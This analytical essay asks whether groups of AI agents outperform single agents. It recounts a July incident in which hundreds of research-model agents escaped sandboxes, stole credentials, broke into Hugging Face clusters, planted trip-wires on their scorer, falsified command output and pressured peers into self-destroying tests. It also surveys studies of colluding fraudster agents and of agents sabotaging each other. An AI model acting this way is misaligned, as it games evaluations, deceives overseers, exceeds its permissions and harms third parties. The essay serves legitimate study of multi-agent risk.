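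Let v be the chance of completing the task in the example. One agent has a 0.1% chance, and two agents that share have a chance of (1 − 0.9²)³, or about 0.7%, which is more than three times the sum of their separate chances. Two groups of 12 have a 37% chance each and a 78% chance together, which is still more than the sum of 74%. But two groups of 25 have an 80% chance each, which adds up to 160%. No probability can be higher than 100%, so v is not superadditive for groups of this size.

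Combining the groups of 25 still helps, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 96% if they stay apart and 98.5% if they share. When v is a probability, superadditivity is therefore a stricter test than beating the same agents working separately, and a large, very successful group can fail it.

Other measures give different results for the same 50 agents. If v is the expected number of distinct discoveries, each agent alone has a value of 0.3, and these values sum to 15, but the group can make at most three. The group's value is then much less than the sum of its members' values, because most of their work is duplicated. But suppose each agent has its own task, and the same three discoveries together would solve all of the tasks, as a trick that fooled a shared scorer would have done in July. On average, the sharing group passes about 49 tasks, while the isolated agents pass 0.05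 in total. If v is the expected number of tasks passed, it is superadditive at every group size.

Competition can have a similar effect. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2015), in *Scientific Collaboration*, simulated researchers racing to finish a problem of ten steps, each with a 50% chance of passing a step in any period. Collaborators share each step they pass. Two collaborators have a 75% chance of passing a step, which is less than the sum of their separate chances. But only the first to finish gets the reward, and a small advantage at each step can decide most races when there are many steps. When two of three researchers collaborated, their combined reward per unit of time rose from 0.83 to 1.44, and the third researcher's fell from 0.42 to 0.11. About half of the pair's gain came from the third researcher's loss.

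A weaker condition, max-superadditivity, requires only that a group do at least as well as its best member. A group can fail even this if it talks a good member out of the right answer. The condition also doesn't specify what the member has to work with when alone. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two agents half of a puzzle each and found that they usually did worse than one agent with the whole puzzle. But neither half was enough to determine the answer, so an agent alone with its half would have had little chance. A pair can therefore do better than either member would with only its half, but worse than one agent with the whole puzzle.

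### One agent with the whole budget

In the worked example, the 50 agents make 150 tries between them. If one agent works fifty times as long, keeps a record of what it finds, and makes 50 independent tries at each discovery, its chance of success is the same: (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)³, or 98.5%. Sharing helps the 50 agents only because, without it, no agent can build on what another has found.

The lone agent can do even better by stopping as soon as it makes a discovery and saving the remaining tries for the next one. It then fails only if 150 tries produce fewer than three successes, which happens about once in 47,000 cases. A group could match this if its members checked the board after every try and worked only on what was still missing.

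Tran and Kiela (2026) give a more general argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let C be everything a single agent can see, and let M be the messages that a group would produce from C. Anyone who has C can produce M and then answer exactly as the group would. Passing messages can lose information about the right answer but cannot add any, so the lowest error rate achievable with C is never higher than the lowest achievable with M.

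This argument is correct, but it describes the best possible use of C, and real models use long texts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela therefore expect groups to catch up with a single agent that handles its context badly enough. The argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. In July, each agent ran commands in its own sandbox and posted what it had learned, so the board held information that no agent had started with. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a related theorem by Ao and colleagues that applies only if the agents receive no new signals, such as tool output.

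A fair comparison has to give the lone agent the same help as the group. *PACE* (2026), a pooled analysis of such comparisons, recommends first measuring the best one agent can do at each budget, and giving any automatic checker to both the lone agent and the group. If only the group has a checker, it can seem better at finding answers just because it has a better way of recognising them.

### Shared blind spots, false reports and reading

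The 98.5% figure assumes that agents fail independently, which is unlikely if they are copies of one model. Suppose each discovery has a 20% chance of being beyond every copy. To keep the average chance at 10%, each agent must have a 12.5% chance of making each discovery that is within reach. Fifty agents that share their discoveries then have a probability of 0.8 × (1 − 0.875⁵⁰), or about 80%, of making a given discovery, and about a 51% chance of making all three.

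More copies would hardly help, because even an infinite number could not exceed 0.8³, or 51.2%. The same limit applies to one agent running the same model for a very long time. Shared blind spots therefore make large groups of copies less capable than a simple calculation suggests, but they don't make one agent a better choice.

Anchan and Sen analyse a case in which a group of copies could outperform a single agent. The single agent may still fail some fraction of the time however long it thinks, for example because it keeps building on an early mistake. Separate copies also all fail together some fraction of the time. If these shared failures are rarer than the failures that longer thinking doesn't fix, enough copies will outperform the single agent on the same total budget, provided there is some way to tell which copy is right.

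False reports can do as much damage as blind spots. In the original example, if each agent also has a 1% chance of posting a false version of each discovery, which the others cannot tell from a real one, about one report in eleven is false. If the group picks a report at random for each discovery, its chance of getting all three right falls to about 74%. If each agent's chance of posting a false version is 5%, the group's chance falls to about 30%. Adding agents does not solve this, because they post false reports as well as true ones.

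Agents can avoid most of this loss if testing a report takes little effort. The July agents could easily test their formula for the flags, but not their false belief in a judge. A lone agent can also misjudge its own tries. If it did so at the same rate, it would do no better than the group in this model, although it could not pass the mistake on to a thousand others.

Agents also need time to read each other's messages. Suppose that following each other agent's messages takes 1% of an agent's time, and that an agent's chance of making each discovery is proportional to the time it has left. With 50 agents, each spends almost half its time reading and has about a 5% chance of making each discovery, so the group's chance of success is about 80%. With 90 agents it is 25%, and with 101 the agents have no time for anything but reading.

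Boyer-Kassem and Imbert argue that sharing results should take little time, since collaborators in their model communicate only when someone has passed a step, and checking a solution is usually quicker than finding it. That would be true of a board that held only three discoveries, but the July board held far more. Mailboxes and reply labels did spare agents from reading all of it.

### What could still favour a group

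Even if sharing alone is no better than a notebook, a group may still have at least five advantages over one long-lived agent.

The simplest advantage of a group is speed. Suppose a try takes a day and each discovery depends on the one before. In the worked example, a lone agent needs 30 days on average. Fifty agents that share their discoveries usually need three days, though they make about 150 tries to the lone agent's 30. With a deadline of five days, the lone agent has a 0.9% chance of succeeding, while the group is almost certain to succeed. A larger token budget does not help the lone agent if it can make only one try a day. Speed matters in hacking because the defenders may fix a flaw or cancel a stolen password at any time.

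Agents may also have access to different resources. If only five of the 50 sandboxes contain what an agent needs for one of the discoveries, an agent placed in a random sandbox has at most a 10% chance of completing the task, however long it runs. The group has a 41% chance with one try per agent. This advantage comes from the group's access to more sandboxes. A single agent with access to all 50 would not have the 10% limit, so a comparison with the group depends on whether the single agent is given that access.

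A third possible source is limited working memory. As an agent works, its context (the text it can see at once) fills up, and the model tends to make more mistakes. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with invented figures for an agent that has to reconcile 100 transactions in a ledger. If its error rate rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 19% on the last, a single agent would get all 100 right about twice in 100,000 attempts. If twenty agents instead did five transactions each and passed on a short summary, with a loss of about 2% at each handover, they would succeed about 16% of the time. The example shows how a small effect at each step can become very large over a long task.

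A single agent could get much of the same benefit by replacing its old notes with a summary every few steps. Anchan and Sen point out that such methods already exist and that they lose information at each summary, just as a handover does. Limited memory is therefore a reason to start again with a clean context, which may not require a second agent. It is a clearer reason to use a group when the agents must keep many details in mind at once and no short summary would be enough.

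Varied approaches could help with blind spots. Suppose that 25 of the agents run one model and 25 run another, with the same chances as before but with independent blind spots. Their chance of success is about 85%, compared with 51% for 50 copies of one model. The agents in July had little variety of this kind, since nearly all of them ran the research model.

Copies of one model can still differ because they start from different tasks and notice different things. A single agent that has spent days on a wrong idea may keep returning to it, so its attempts are not independent. If its 50 attempts at each discovery were only as effective as ten independent ones, its chance in the original example would be 28% instead of 98.5%. But it could instead learn from its failures and do better than 50 fresh agents. Copies that read the same board can also become less varied, as they did when they all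 came to believe in the same judge.

The last source of advantage is the clearest example of something a single agent could not do on any budget. Suppose one of the three discoveries requires a test that ends the run of any agent that performs it. A lone agent can perform the test but can never use the result, so its chance of completing the task is zero. If 49 agents can perform the test and report the result while one waits to finish the task, the group's chance is still about 98%.

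This depends on the result outlasting the agent. A developer could let a lone agent save its notes and start a new run from them, but the new run would be a second agent by the definition used here. The July agents did not need this, because their messages stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them stopped.

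## What the July group achieved that lone agents probably could not

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but according to the two investigations, only a few of them made the discoveries that advanced it.

### The course of the intrusion

An agent first needed internet access, which it could get without a group. According to OpenAI, agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July, about 16 hours before the first sign of messages in the rebuilt package store.

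At 03:32 on 9 July, an agent posted to the message board a key and instructions for breaking into a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Five hours later, agents ran their first code there, and by the evening two of them had set up a full command line. The environment gave the agents more flexible internet access than the package store did, and they later used it as a base for the Hugging Face attack.

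PHASEONE10841 had asked the board for Hugging Face login details to get a dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent called 38148c found and posted credentials that users had left exposed. Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14 and says they were in a public dataset. Neither report explains the difference, but one credential that allowed uploads would have been enough for what followed.

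A lone agent could probably have found exposed Hugging Face credentials too. On 13 May, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had already used one while looking for a missing file. But posting the credentials helped the other agents a great deal. OpenAI told the investigators that it had not seen any agent succeed in opening a Hugging Face account, so an agent needed somebody else's credentials to upload anything.

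The agents made little progress for the rest of 10 July. They asked for access to private datasets, and a few got it, but Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. At about 04:40 on 11 July, 38148c uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return files it should have kept private. An agent called CURRENT reproduced the method and posted its version. By 05:04, some of Hugging Face's own credentials were on the board. MARB051 then began to organise the attack, and the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

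38148c's method could read files but could not run commands. OpenAI describes an agent that confirmed a different method would run commands, but did not use it. Soon afterwards, at 16:07, an agent that Wijk and colleagues identify as JAN183411 used that method on a worker, one of the containers in which Hugging Face processes datasets. OpenAI's report does not name agents, so it is unclear whether JAN183411 had also done the earlier check.

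That evening, an agent built a tool for sending instructions to hacked workers and collecting the results through a public dataset. Other agents could then use the results without accessing the workers directly, and one agent read four result files this way. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by Swarm traces based on public evidence, describes how the agents turned these workers into reusable infrastructure.

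Shortly before midnight, an agent used a hacked worker to obtain a credential for the tool that controls access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed as one system). Early on 12 July, one agent created a container with control over its host machine in a connected cluster, and another created a container in a second cluster. OpenAI says the agents went from the first command on a worker to "administrative and host-level access across multiple Hugging Face clusters" in under 13 hours, so they had this access by about 05:00. Their level of control varied, and in one case administrator-level access let an agent list what was in the cluster but not change it.

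JAN183411 and the other main coordinators had stopped by then, in the mass exit at around 01:30. The attack continued for another day with fewer agents. At 20:18 on 11 July, an agent had extracted a key to Hugging Face's private network. More than 26 hours later, agents used it to join that network, and within two hours they had downloaded private source code. OpenAI does not say whether the agent that found the key was still running, but the others could use the key even if it had stopped.

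Swarm traces found that the agents searched widely for information about their test, including in Hugging Face's internal Slack messages. They obtained a private archive and a 731-megabyte file from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. But Wijk and colleagues report that most agents had joined the attack mainly to trick the scorer, and that it produced nothing useful for doing so. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

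### How many agents the intrusion needed

Hugging Face could not tell from its own records that hundreds of separate agents were involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed a single "autonomous agent framework" that acted through many short-lived sandboxes.

OpenAI's report also suggests that one agent did much of the work. It credits one run of the research model with the "principal confirmed Hugging Face compromise chain", which included uploading to repositories, reading files from workers, retrieving private data and setting up private command channels. Wijk and colleagues instead credit 38148c with the file-reading method and JAN183411 with running the first code. Both accounts could be right. Other agents copied 38148c's method as soon as it was on the board, so JAN183411 may have repeated that step and then gone much further. In that case, the intrusion depended heavily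 on one very active agent that started from what others had found.

The number of actions Hugging Face recorded does not show how many agents were needed. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* replays 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of them on 11 July. In the earlier ExploitGym tests, GPT-5.5 made about one call every 11 seconds. At that pace, a single agent taking one action per call could have carried out all of the 11 July actions in about 24 hours.

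This is not a realistic estimate of what one agent would have done that day. Hugging Face's log leaves out most of the work behind the attack, such as reading source code, testing ideas elsewhere and trying approaches that failed. Hundreds of agents could do that work at the same time. But many of the logged actions probably repeated one another, and a lone agent could have skipped the repeats.

The strongest argument for the group's advantage is its speed. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference, in which OpenAI said that sharing messages and working in parallel let the agents "move quite rapidly". OpenAI was describing the later break-in to its own systems, but the agents worked in much the same way at Hugging Face, where they had only about two days between reading the first files and losing access. A lone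 agent might have needed longer, though it would also have been less conspicuous, and Hugging Face might have taken longer to notice it.

The intrusion could also reflect weak defences more than the agents' skill. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that security engineers should see it as an operational failure, because OpenAI isolated its agents but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. This is a good reason not to treat the sandbox escape as evidence of what a group can do, especially since agents got online before they had a board. The argument is less convincing for the later steps, when agents found new flaws in another company's systems and combined them with stolen credentials.

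### Self-risking experiments

The agents' experiments on the scorer give clearer evidence that a group can do something a lone agent cannot. The scorer started only after an agent's run had ended, so no agent could observe its own scoring.

An agent called 49903 had the idea of leaving behind a script that would send the board a message when the scorer opened the flag file. The experiment was risky for the agent, because the script could interfere with the scorer and make the agent fail its task.

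Several agents near the end of their budgets tried the idea on the morning of 9 July. After some false alarms, the scorer clearly set off a few trip-wires, which sent messages. Most of these messages showed only that some process had read the flag. Interest then faded until PHASEONE[big] put a series of agents in charge of the idea and told them to recruit others with little budget left. PHASEONE[big] wanted to know how the scorer ran and, ideally, whether a volunteer had passed.

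The volunteers recruited on 10 July seem to have sent nothing back from the scorer. Early the next day, URI23816B agreed to try, and at least half a dozen agents helped with its script. After it submitted, the board received the beginning of the exact command that started the scorer. Later volunteers used this to aim their own trip-wires more precisely. One of them, EARLY[big], still had a very large budget and worried about giving it up, but agreed after other agents urged it on. The investigators could not determine what its test revealed.

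Other volunteers tried to shut down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether the test system would replace it with an altered copy from the package store. If the system did not replace it, the volunteer could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail. In one case, another agent allowed the test only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath".

Some recruiters pressed hard. KAM1196A had promised to run one of these tests but tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that KAM1196A was already "poisoned" and so had no score to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise. The investigators' analysis does not show whether it then ran the test.

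The recruiters were wrong about what a poisoned agent would lose by destroying its own run. There was no judge, so the agent may have given up an almost certain pass.

One agent's failed experiment could still be useful to the others. On 9 July, an agent reported that its container had crashed and returned to an earlier state. Other agents wanted to cause such resets on purpose, and one of them, 62370, urged 53927 to try because it had little budget left. 53927 announced its test and never reported back, and its transcript ends just after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Isolated agents with the same idea could each have ended their runs in the same way.

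A lone agent can never learn from a test that ends its run, but it can learn from a reset if it has somewhere to keep notes. The investigators found that one agent came across messages it had written before a reset and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. A lone agent could also have kept notes for itself in the package store. So although several agents monitored the resets, one might have been enough.

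Notes can also help agents that start much later. On 13 July, agents stole a key from the package store that let them create administrator accounts. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model found the key material in the store and used it to regain administrator rights. This was an advantage over isolated agents, but it did not require a large group, because one agent could have left the material there and another could have found it.

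### METR and Redwood's judgement

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the board reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability "likely would not have been able to accomplish on their own". Their list covers four kinds of work:

- building easier versions of many target programs and getting the package store to keep them
- learning about the scorer through trip-wires
- developing tools to falsify command output in transcripts
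- building shared infrastructure, which included internet access through the Modal environment, automatic monitoring of resets and, by 13 July, administrator rights over the package store

This list leaves out the intrusion into Hugging Face, the group's best-known achievement. The investigators write that the group "in many cases" did things that long-lived agents could not have done, but they do not say this about the intrusion in particular.

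They also point out how uncertain the judgement is. It is hard to know how difficult these milestones were without further experiments, which they could not run on the research model. They could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. There was no control group of similar agents working on the same tasks without a board.

OpenAI's records contain a few partial comparisons, which mostly suggest that individual agents were very capable. On 9 July, two agents gained control of the virtual machine around their containers, and OpenAI says the second did so independently. At least three agents seem to have falsified command output before the method that spread on the message board appeared. In June, agents had also gained administrator rights over the package store through a different flaw. But the agents had some kind of message board in all of these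 cases, so none shows what an isolated agent could do. The first agent thought to have gained administrator rights in June had read the notes on the earlier board, and another agent may have been giving it instructions.

The group also left some of this work unfinished: as far as either investigation found, it never got the test system to load one of its altered target programs. Wijk and colleagues note that the administrator rights would have made it easy to put the altered copies in the store, so an agent with those rights might not have needed the elaborate method the group developed earlier.

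The evidence therefore supports some claims about groups much better than others:

| Achievement | Did the group do better than its best member would alone? | Better than the same agents in isolation? | Better than one agent with the whole budget? | Could no single agent have done it on any budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Probably | Probably | Unclear, but probably faster | No evidence |
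| Altered target programs | Probably | Probably | Unclear | No evidence |
| Information from trip-wires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an agent gets only one run |
| Tools to falsify output | Probably | Probably | Unclear | No evidence |
| Administrator rights over the package store | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No evidence |

The argument for putting the intrusion in the first two columns is that agents often used each other's discoveries. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, read ten protected rows of a dataset with a Hugging Face credential it took from the board, so it did not have to find the credential or the flaw that had exposed it. Hundreds of agents started with this kind of advantage on 11 July, so the group almost certainly got into more of Hugging Face's systems than the same agents would have working separately.

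It is harder to say whether any isolated agent would have reached the clusters. With 700 agents trying, the best one might have found every step by itself, and 38148c did find two of the early steps. But 38148c was searching for credentials because another agent had asked for them. Without the board, it might have spent its time on something else.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of other agents, which could serve as a rough control group. OpenAI could count how many of them got online, found exposed credentials or attacked another company without using a board. It would have to compare agents with similar tasks and budgets, because the agents on the board tended to have harder tasks and longer runs. Neither report includes such a comparison, and the investigators could not have made one because nearly all their transcripts came from agents that had used the board.

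The trip-wires are the only achievement that clearly supports all four claims, and what they revealed was modest. As far as the investigators could tell, the group did not learn whether any volunteer had passed. That was the most valuable thing a trip-wire could have revealed, because a pass for a computed flag would have shown the agents that the judge they were trying to fool did not exist.

The group may even have done worse than isolated agents at passing their tasks, which was what the agents cared about most. An isolated agent could have computed its own flag, submitted it and passed, but agents on the board heard from others that the scorer would reject such a flag. An isolated agent might have formed the same mistaken belief after reading the ExploitGym paper, but it would not have had hundreds of others confirming it.

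Neither report gives separate pass rates for agents that used the board and those that did not. Such rates would be hard to interpret, because many agents probably stopped in the mass exit on 12 July before they could submit anything. The investigators do not know whether these agents would have succeeded with more time. They found no evidence that the group had discovered a general way past the scorer by the end of 13 July, apart from the computed flags, which it was afraid to use.

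## Controlled comparisons of groups and single agents

The July records have no control group, but researchers can measure what communication adds by giving similar agents the same task with and without a way to communicate. Few experiments also test one agent with the group's whole budget, which is necessary to find out whether the task needed a group.

### Searches that agents can divide

The experiment closest in subject to July comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic set 45 agents to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and they all shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran other agents in parallel without a forum and assigned each a section of code.

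With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (about ten per million), and the isolated agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about three per million). But Anthropic had told the isolated agents to look in the core directories, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside them. Within those directories, the group found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the isolated agents' three. Some of the remaining difference could be due to chance, because the isolated agents found only 21 vulnerabilities.

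The group's rate within the core directories is also hard to interpret. It counts tokens the group used elsewhere, which makes the group look less efficient than it was. But the figures seem to cover only the text that agents wrote, so they may leave out the tokens used to read the forum. A bigger problem is that the group had both a forum and the freedom to search anywhere, while the isolated agents had neither. A third set of agents with the same freedom but no forum would show how much the forum contributed.

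The two methods had only 12 finds in common, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. However, those 12 were more than half of what the isolated agents found. Some agents in the group built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that groups that do this will eventually outperform isolated agents, but the experiment does not show that they already do.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small groups on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some groups, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs. In others, they reported to a coordinator, talked to one another, or did both.

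The groups gained most on financial analysis, where agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately. A single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a group with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, a relative gain of 81%. But groups whose members never communicated gained 57%, so most of the improvement did not depend on communication.

Communication mattered more when the agents had to find information on the web. Groups whose members talked to one another did 9% better than a single agent, while groups whose members worked separately did 35% worse. This gap probably overstates the value of communication, because the final step in the separate groups only joined the outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote.

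### More agents or more tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a group of agents achieved a 90% gain over a single agent. Extra tokens may explain part of that gain, since Epoch AI calculated that the group used 3.75 times as many as the single agent. In the group, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided each question among subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. The single agent also ran Opus 4. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the group split up the work and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

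Anthropic thinks using more tokens is the main reason such groups work. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores.

This does not mean that 80% of the group's gain came from tokens, because BrowseComp is a different test and a correlation between tokens and scores cannot show how the single agent would have done with more tokens. Anthropic argues that one agent could not have used so many tokens well because they would not have fitted in its context, but it does not report testing an agent that summarised its notes.

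*PACE* shows more clearly how much the baseline matters. It reanalyses nine studies, in which a group beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons. The group lost its lead in 53 of these when the baseline was instead a vote among several separate answers from the model. Most of those 53 leads had been small enough to be due to chance. Against baselines that used voting or a matched budget, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average may not represent the research as a whole.

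The paper also describes a new test, in which five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debated exam questions for three rounds. They got 56.7% right. A vote among sixteen separate answers got 58.1% right and used fewer tokens, though the difference in accuracy could be chance. Debate made the copies more likely to agree on a mistake. All five gave the same wrong answer on 16% of the questions, compared with 2% when five answers were produced separately.

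Tran and Kiela gave single agents and groups equal numbers of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts, and found that single agents did as well or better. *PACE* reports that the groups trailed by only 0.7 points on average. Half of those comparisons used a method that *PACE* regards as one agent refining its own answer. Excluding that half, the groups led by 0.2 points, so the result is close to a tie.

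*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) also matched computing but reached the opposite conclusion, finding groups more efficient than single agents when both used their best settings. The most efficient method was a mixture of agents, in which one model combines the answers of several others. The same method scored 7 points below voting in the *PACE* test, which used one small model and one set of exam questions. Those limits may explain the disagreement. The largest gain in the study that favoured groups was 9 points on hard tasks, for 15 to 20 times the computing of a single answer. That gain reflects the benefit of more computing, not the advantage of a group over a single agent with the same computing.

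According to *PACE*, communication can add something that extra attempts do not if the agents hold different information, if there is an outside way to tell good answers from bad ones, or if the agents run different models that make different mistakes. The July agents had learned different things in their own sandboxes and could test some of them by running code. Copies of one model debating an exam question that they can all read in full meet none of these conditions, so their poor results are weak evidence about what the July agents gained from the message board.

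### Step-by-step work

Groups did worst when each step depended on the one before. Kim and colleagues tested this with PlanCraft, in which an agent makes objects in the video game Minecraft. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary. A single agent succeeded 57% of the time, and the success rate for every kind of group was 39% to 70% lower.

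Part of this loss arises because the researchers gave the whole group the same maximum number of steps as the single agent, so each member had fewer. A member may then be unable to finish a job that needs one unbroken chain of steps. The July agents each had their own budget, so joining the board did not shorten their runs in this way.

The matching of token budgets was also incomplete. Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as equal in one place but elsewhere estimate that groups needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to reach the same performance. This difference makes the groups' losses on PlanCraft more convincing and their gains on financial analysis less convincing.

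Across all six benchmarks, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results varied very widely between tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This fits their results on fixing software bugs, where a single agent succeeded 52% of the time and every kind of group did slightly worse. But on office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and one kind of group still did 6% better. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time, yet groups with a coordinator did 19% worse.

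Their statistical model also gives the threshold little support. With only the AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents as predictors, it explained 36% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. Adding 16 more terms, including the one the threshold is based on, raised this to 37%.

Step-by-step work can still suit a group if each step needs little knowledge of the others. Anchan and Sen cite a system that split a million-step task into single steps and completed it without an error, which no single agent has come close to doing. In PlanCraft, by contrast, the group had to pass around information that one agent could have kept.

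### Agents that change the same thing

The agents that searched for vulnerabilities rarely depended on one another's work. To test closer cooperation, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. They had a forum and a shared code repository, where agents proposed changes that then had to be merged into the common version.

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. The share they merged fell steeply as the group grew. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

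All the games were bad, so these figures measure how well the agents coordinated, not how well they did the job. Anthropic gives no result for a single agent. It varied the instructions by assigning roles or making one agent the chief executive, but this made little difference.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how adding agents to web development affected token use. Tokens per agent fell until the group had about eight members and then rose, while total use kept increasing as the group grew. The best size presumably depends on how far the work can be divided.

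Copies of one model can also unintentionally interfere with each other's work. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

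Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting goals. It asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

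Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, for up to four hours per run. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A single agent would have had nobody to fight, so the extra agents mostly did harm here. The July agents' tasks did not conflict in this way.

### Facts split between agents

In July, useful information was scattered across many sandboxes. Psychologists study a similar problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone in a group knows favour the wrong choice and the decisive facts are split among its members. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two options and then voted. It ran 400 trials per model.

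Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models were correct 17 to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups had difficulty sharing and weighing the evidence.

The debate test in *PACE* used a version of this task with five agents and four options. A single copy of the model with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. When each agent saw only some of the facts, the group was right 18% of the time after a debate, while a vote among separate answers, using almost as many tokens, was right 1% of the time. The group did better still when the researchers replaced the agents' messages with irrelevant ones, scoring 25%, the same as random guessing. The irrelevant messages seem to have helped by breaking up agreement on the wrong answer, so the debate's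 advantage over the vote may not have come from exchanging facts.

These tests require agents to weigh information against what the rest of the group believes. An agent that receives a stolen password can just try it, so the tests may underestimate how much the July agents gained from shared credentials and code. The tests more closely resemble the question of whether a judge would read the transcripts, where the group agreed on the wrong answer.

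False reports also cause problems, and some models handle them much better than others. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, without being warned that one of them sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

### The fraud experiment

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that agents acting together can create risks that "far exceed individual capabilities". Its test of collusion simulates a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all AI agents. The fraudsters attract users with public posts, gain their trust in private messages and then ask for money.

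Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe the same experiment in more detail in *When AI Agents Collude Online*. They ran it with and without a private channel through which the fraudster agents could share information and plans. With the channel, fraudster agents running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the users, compared with 17% without it. The channel also raised the share of private conversations that ended in fraud from 35% to 60%.

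This is one of the cleaner comparisons between a group and the same agents without contact, and the effect is large. Its exact size is uncertain, because Ren and colleagues report three different figures for another model, DeepSeek-V3, in what appears to be the same set-up: 11%, 12% and 15% of users lost money. They made the comparison with only one model. Most of the other models defrauded 6% of users or fewer in the main experiment, so letting agents communicate does not by itself make them good at fraud.

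The fraudsters could do only what an ordinary social network user can, such as posting, commenting and sending messages, and could not run code. The result therefore concerns persuasion, and provides little evidence about whether a group would be better at finding software flaws. The users were also easy to deceive. When a stronger model played them, the share that DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters deceived fell from 11% to 1%.

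Part of the group's advantage may have come from having ten accounts. Fraudsters could support one another's posts, and those run by DeepSeek-R1 often approached the same user. One agent controlling all ten accounts might have done the same. Ren and colleagues did not test this, so their experiment supports the claim that a group can outperform the same agents in isolation, but not that it can outperform one agent with the same resources.

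### Synergy without greater capability

Another way to test whether a group is more than the sum of its parts is to measure how its members' behaviour fits together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) does this using information theory, in which synergy is information that several sources provide only in combination. For example, if two people each toss a coin, you have to see both coins to know whether they match.

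Riedl had ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to settle into different roles.

One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's error predicts its error in the next round with how well the agents' separate guesses predict it:

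S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's error provides more information about the next round than the sum of what each guess provides separately. Riedl also shuffled the data to check that such results were not due to chance.

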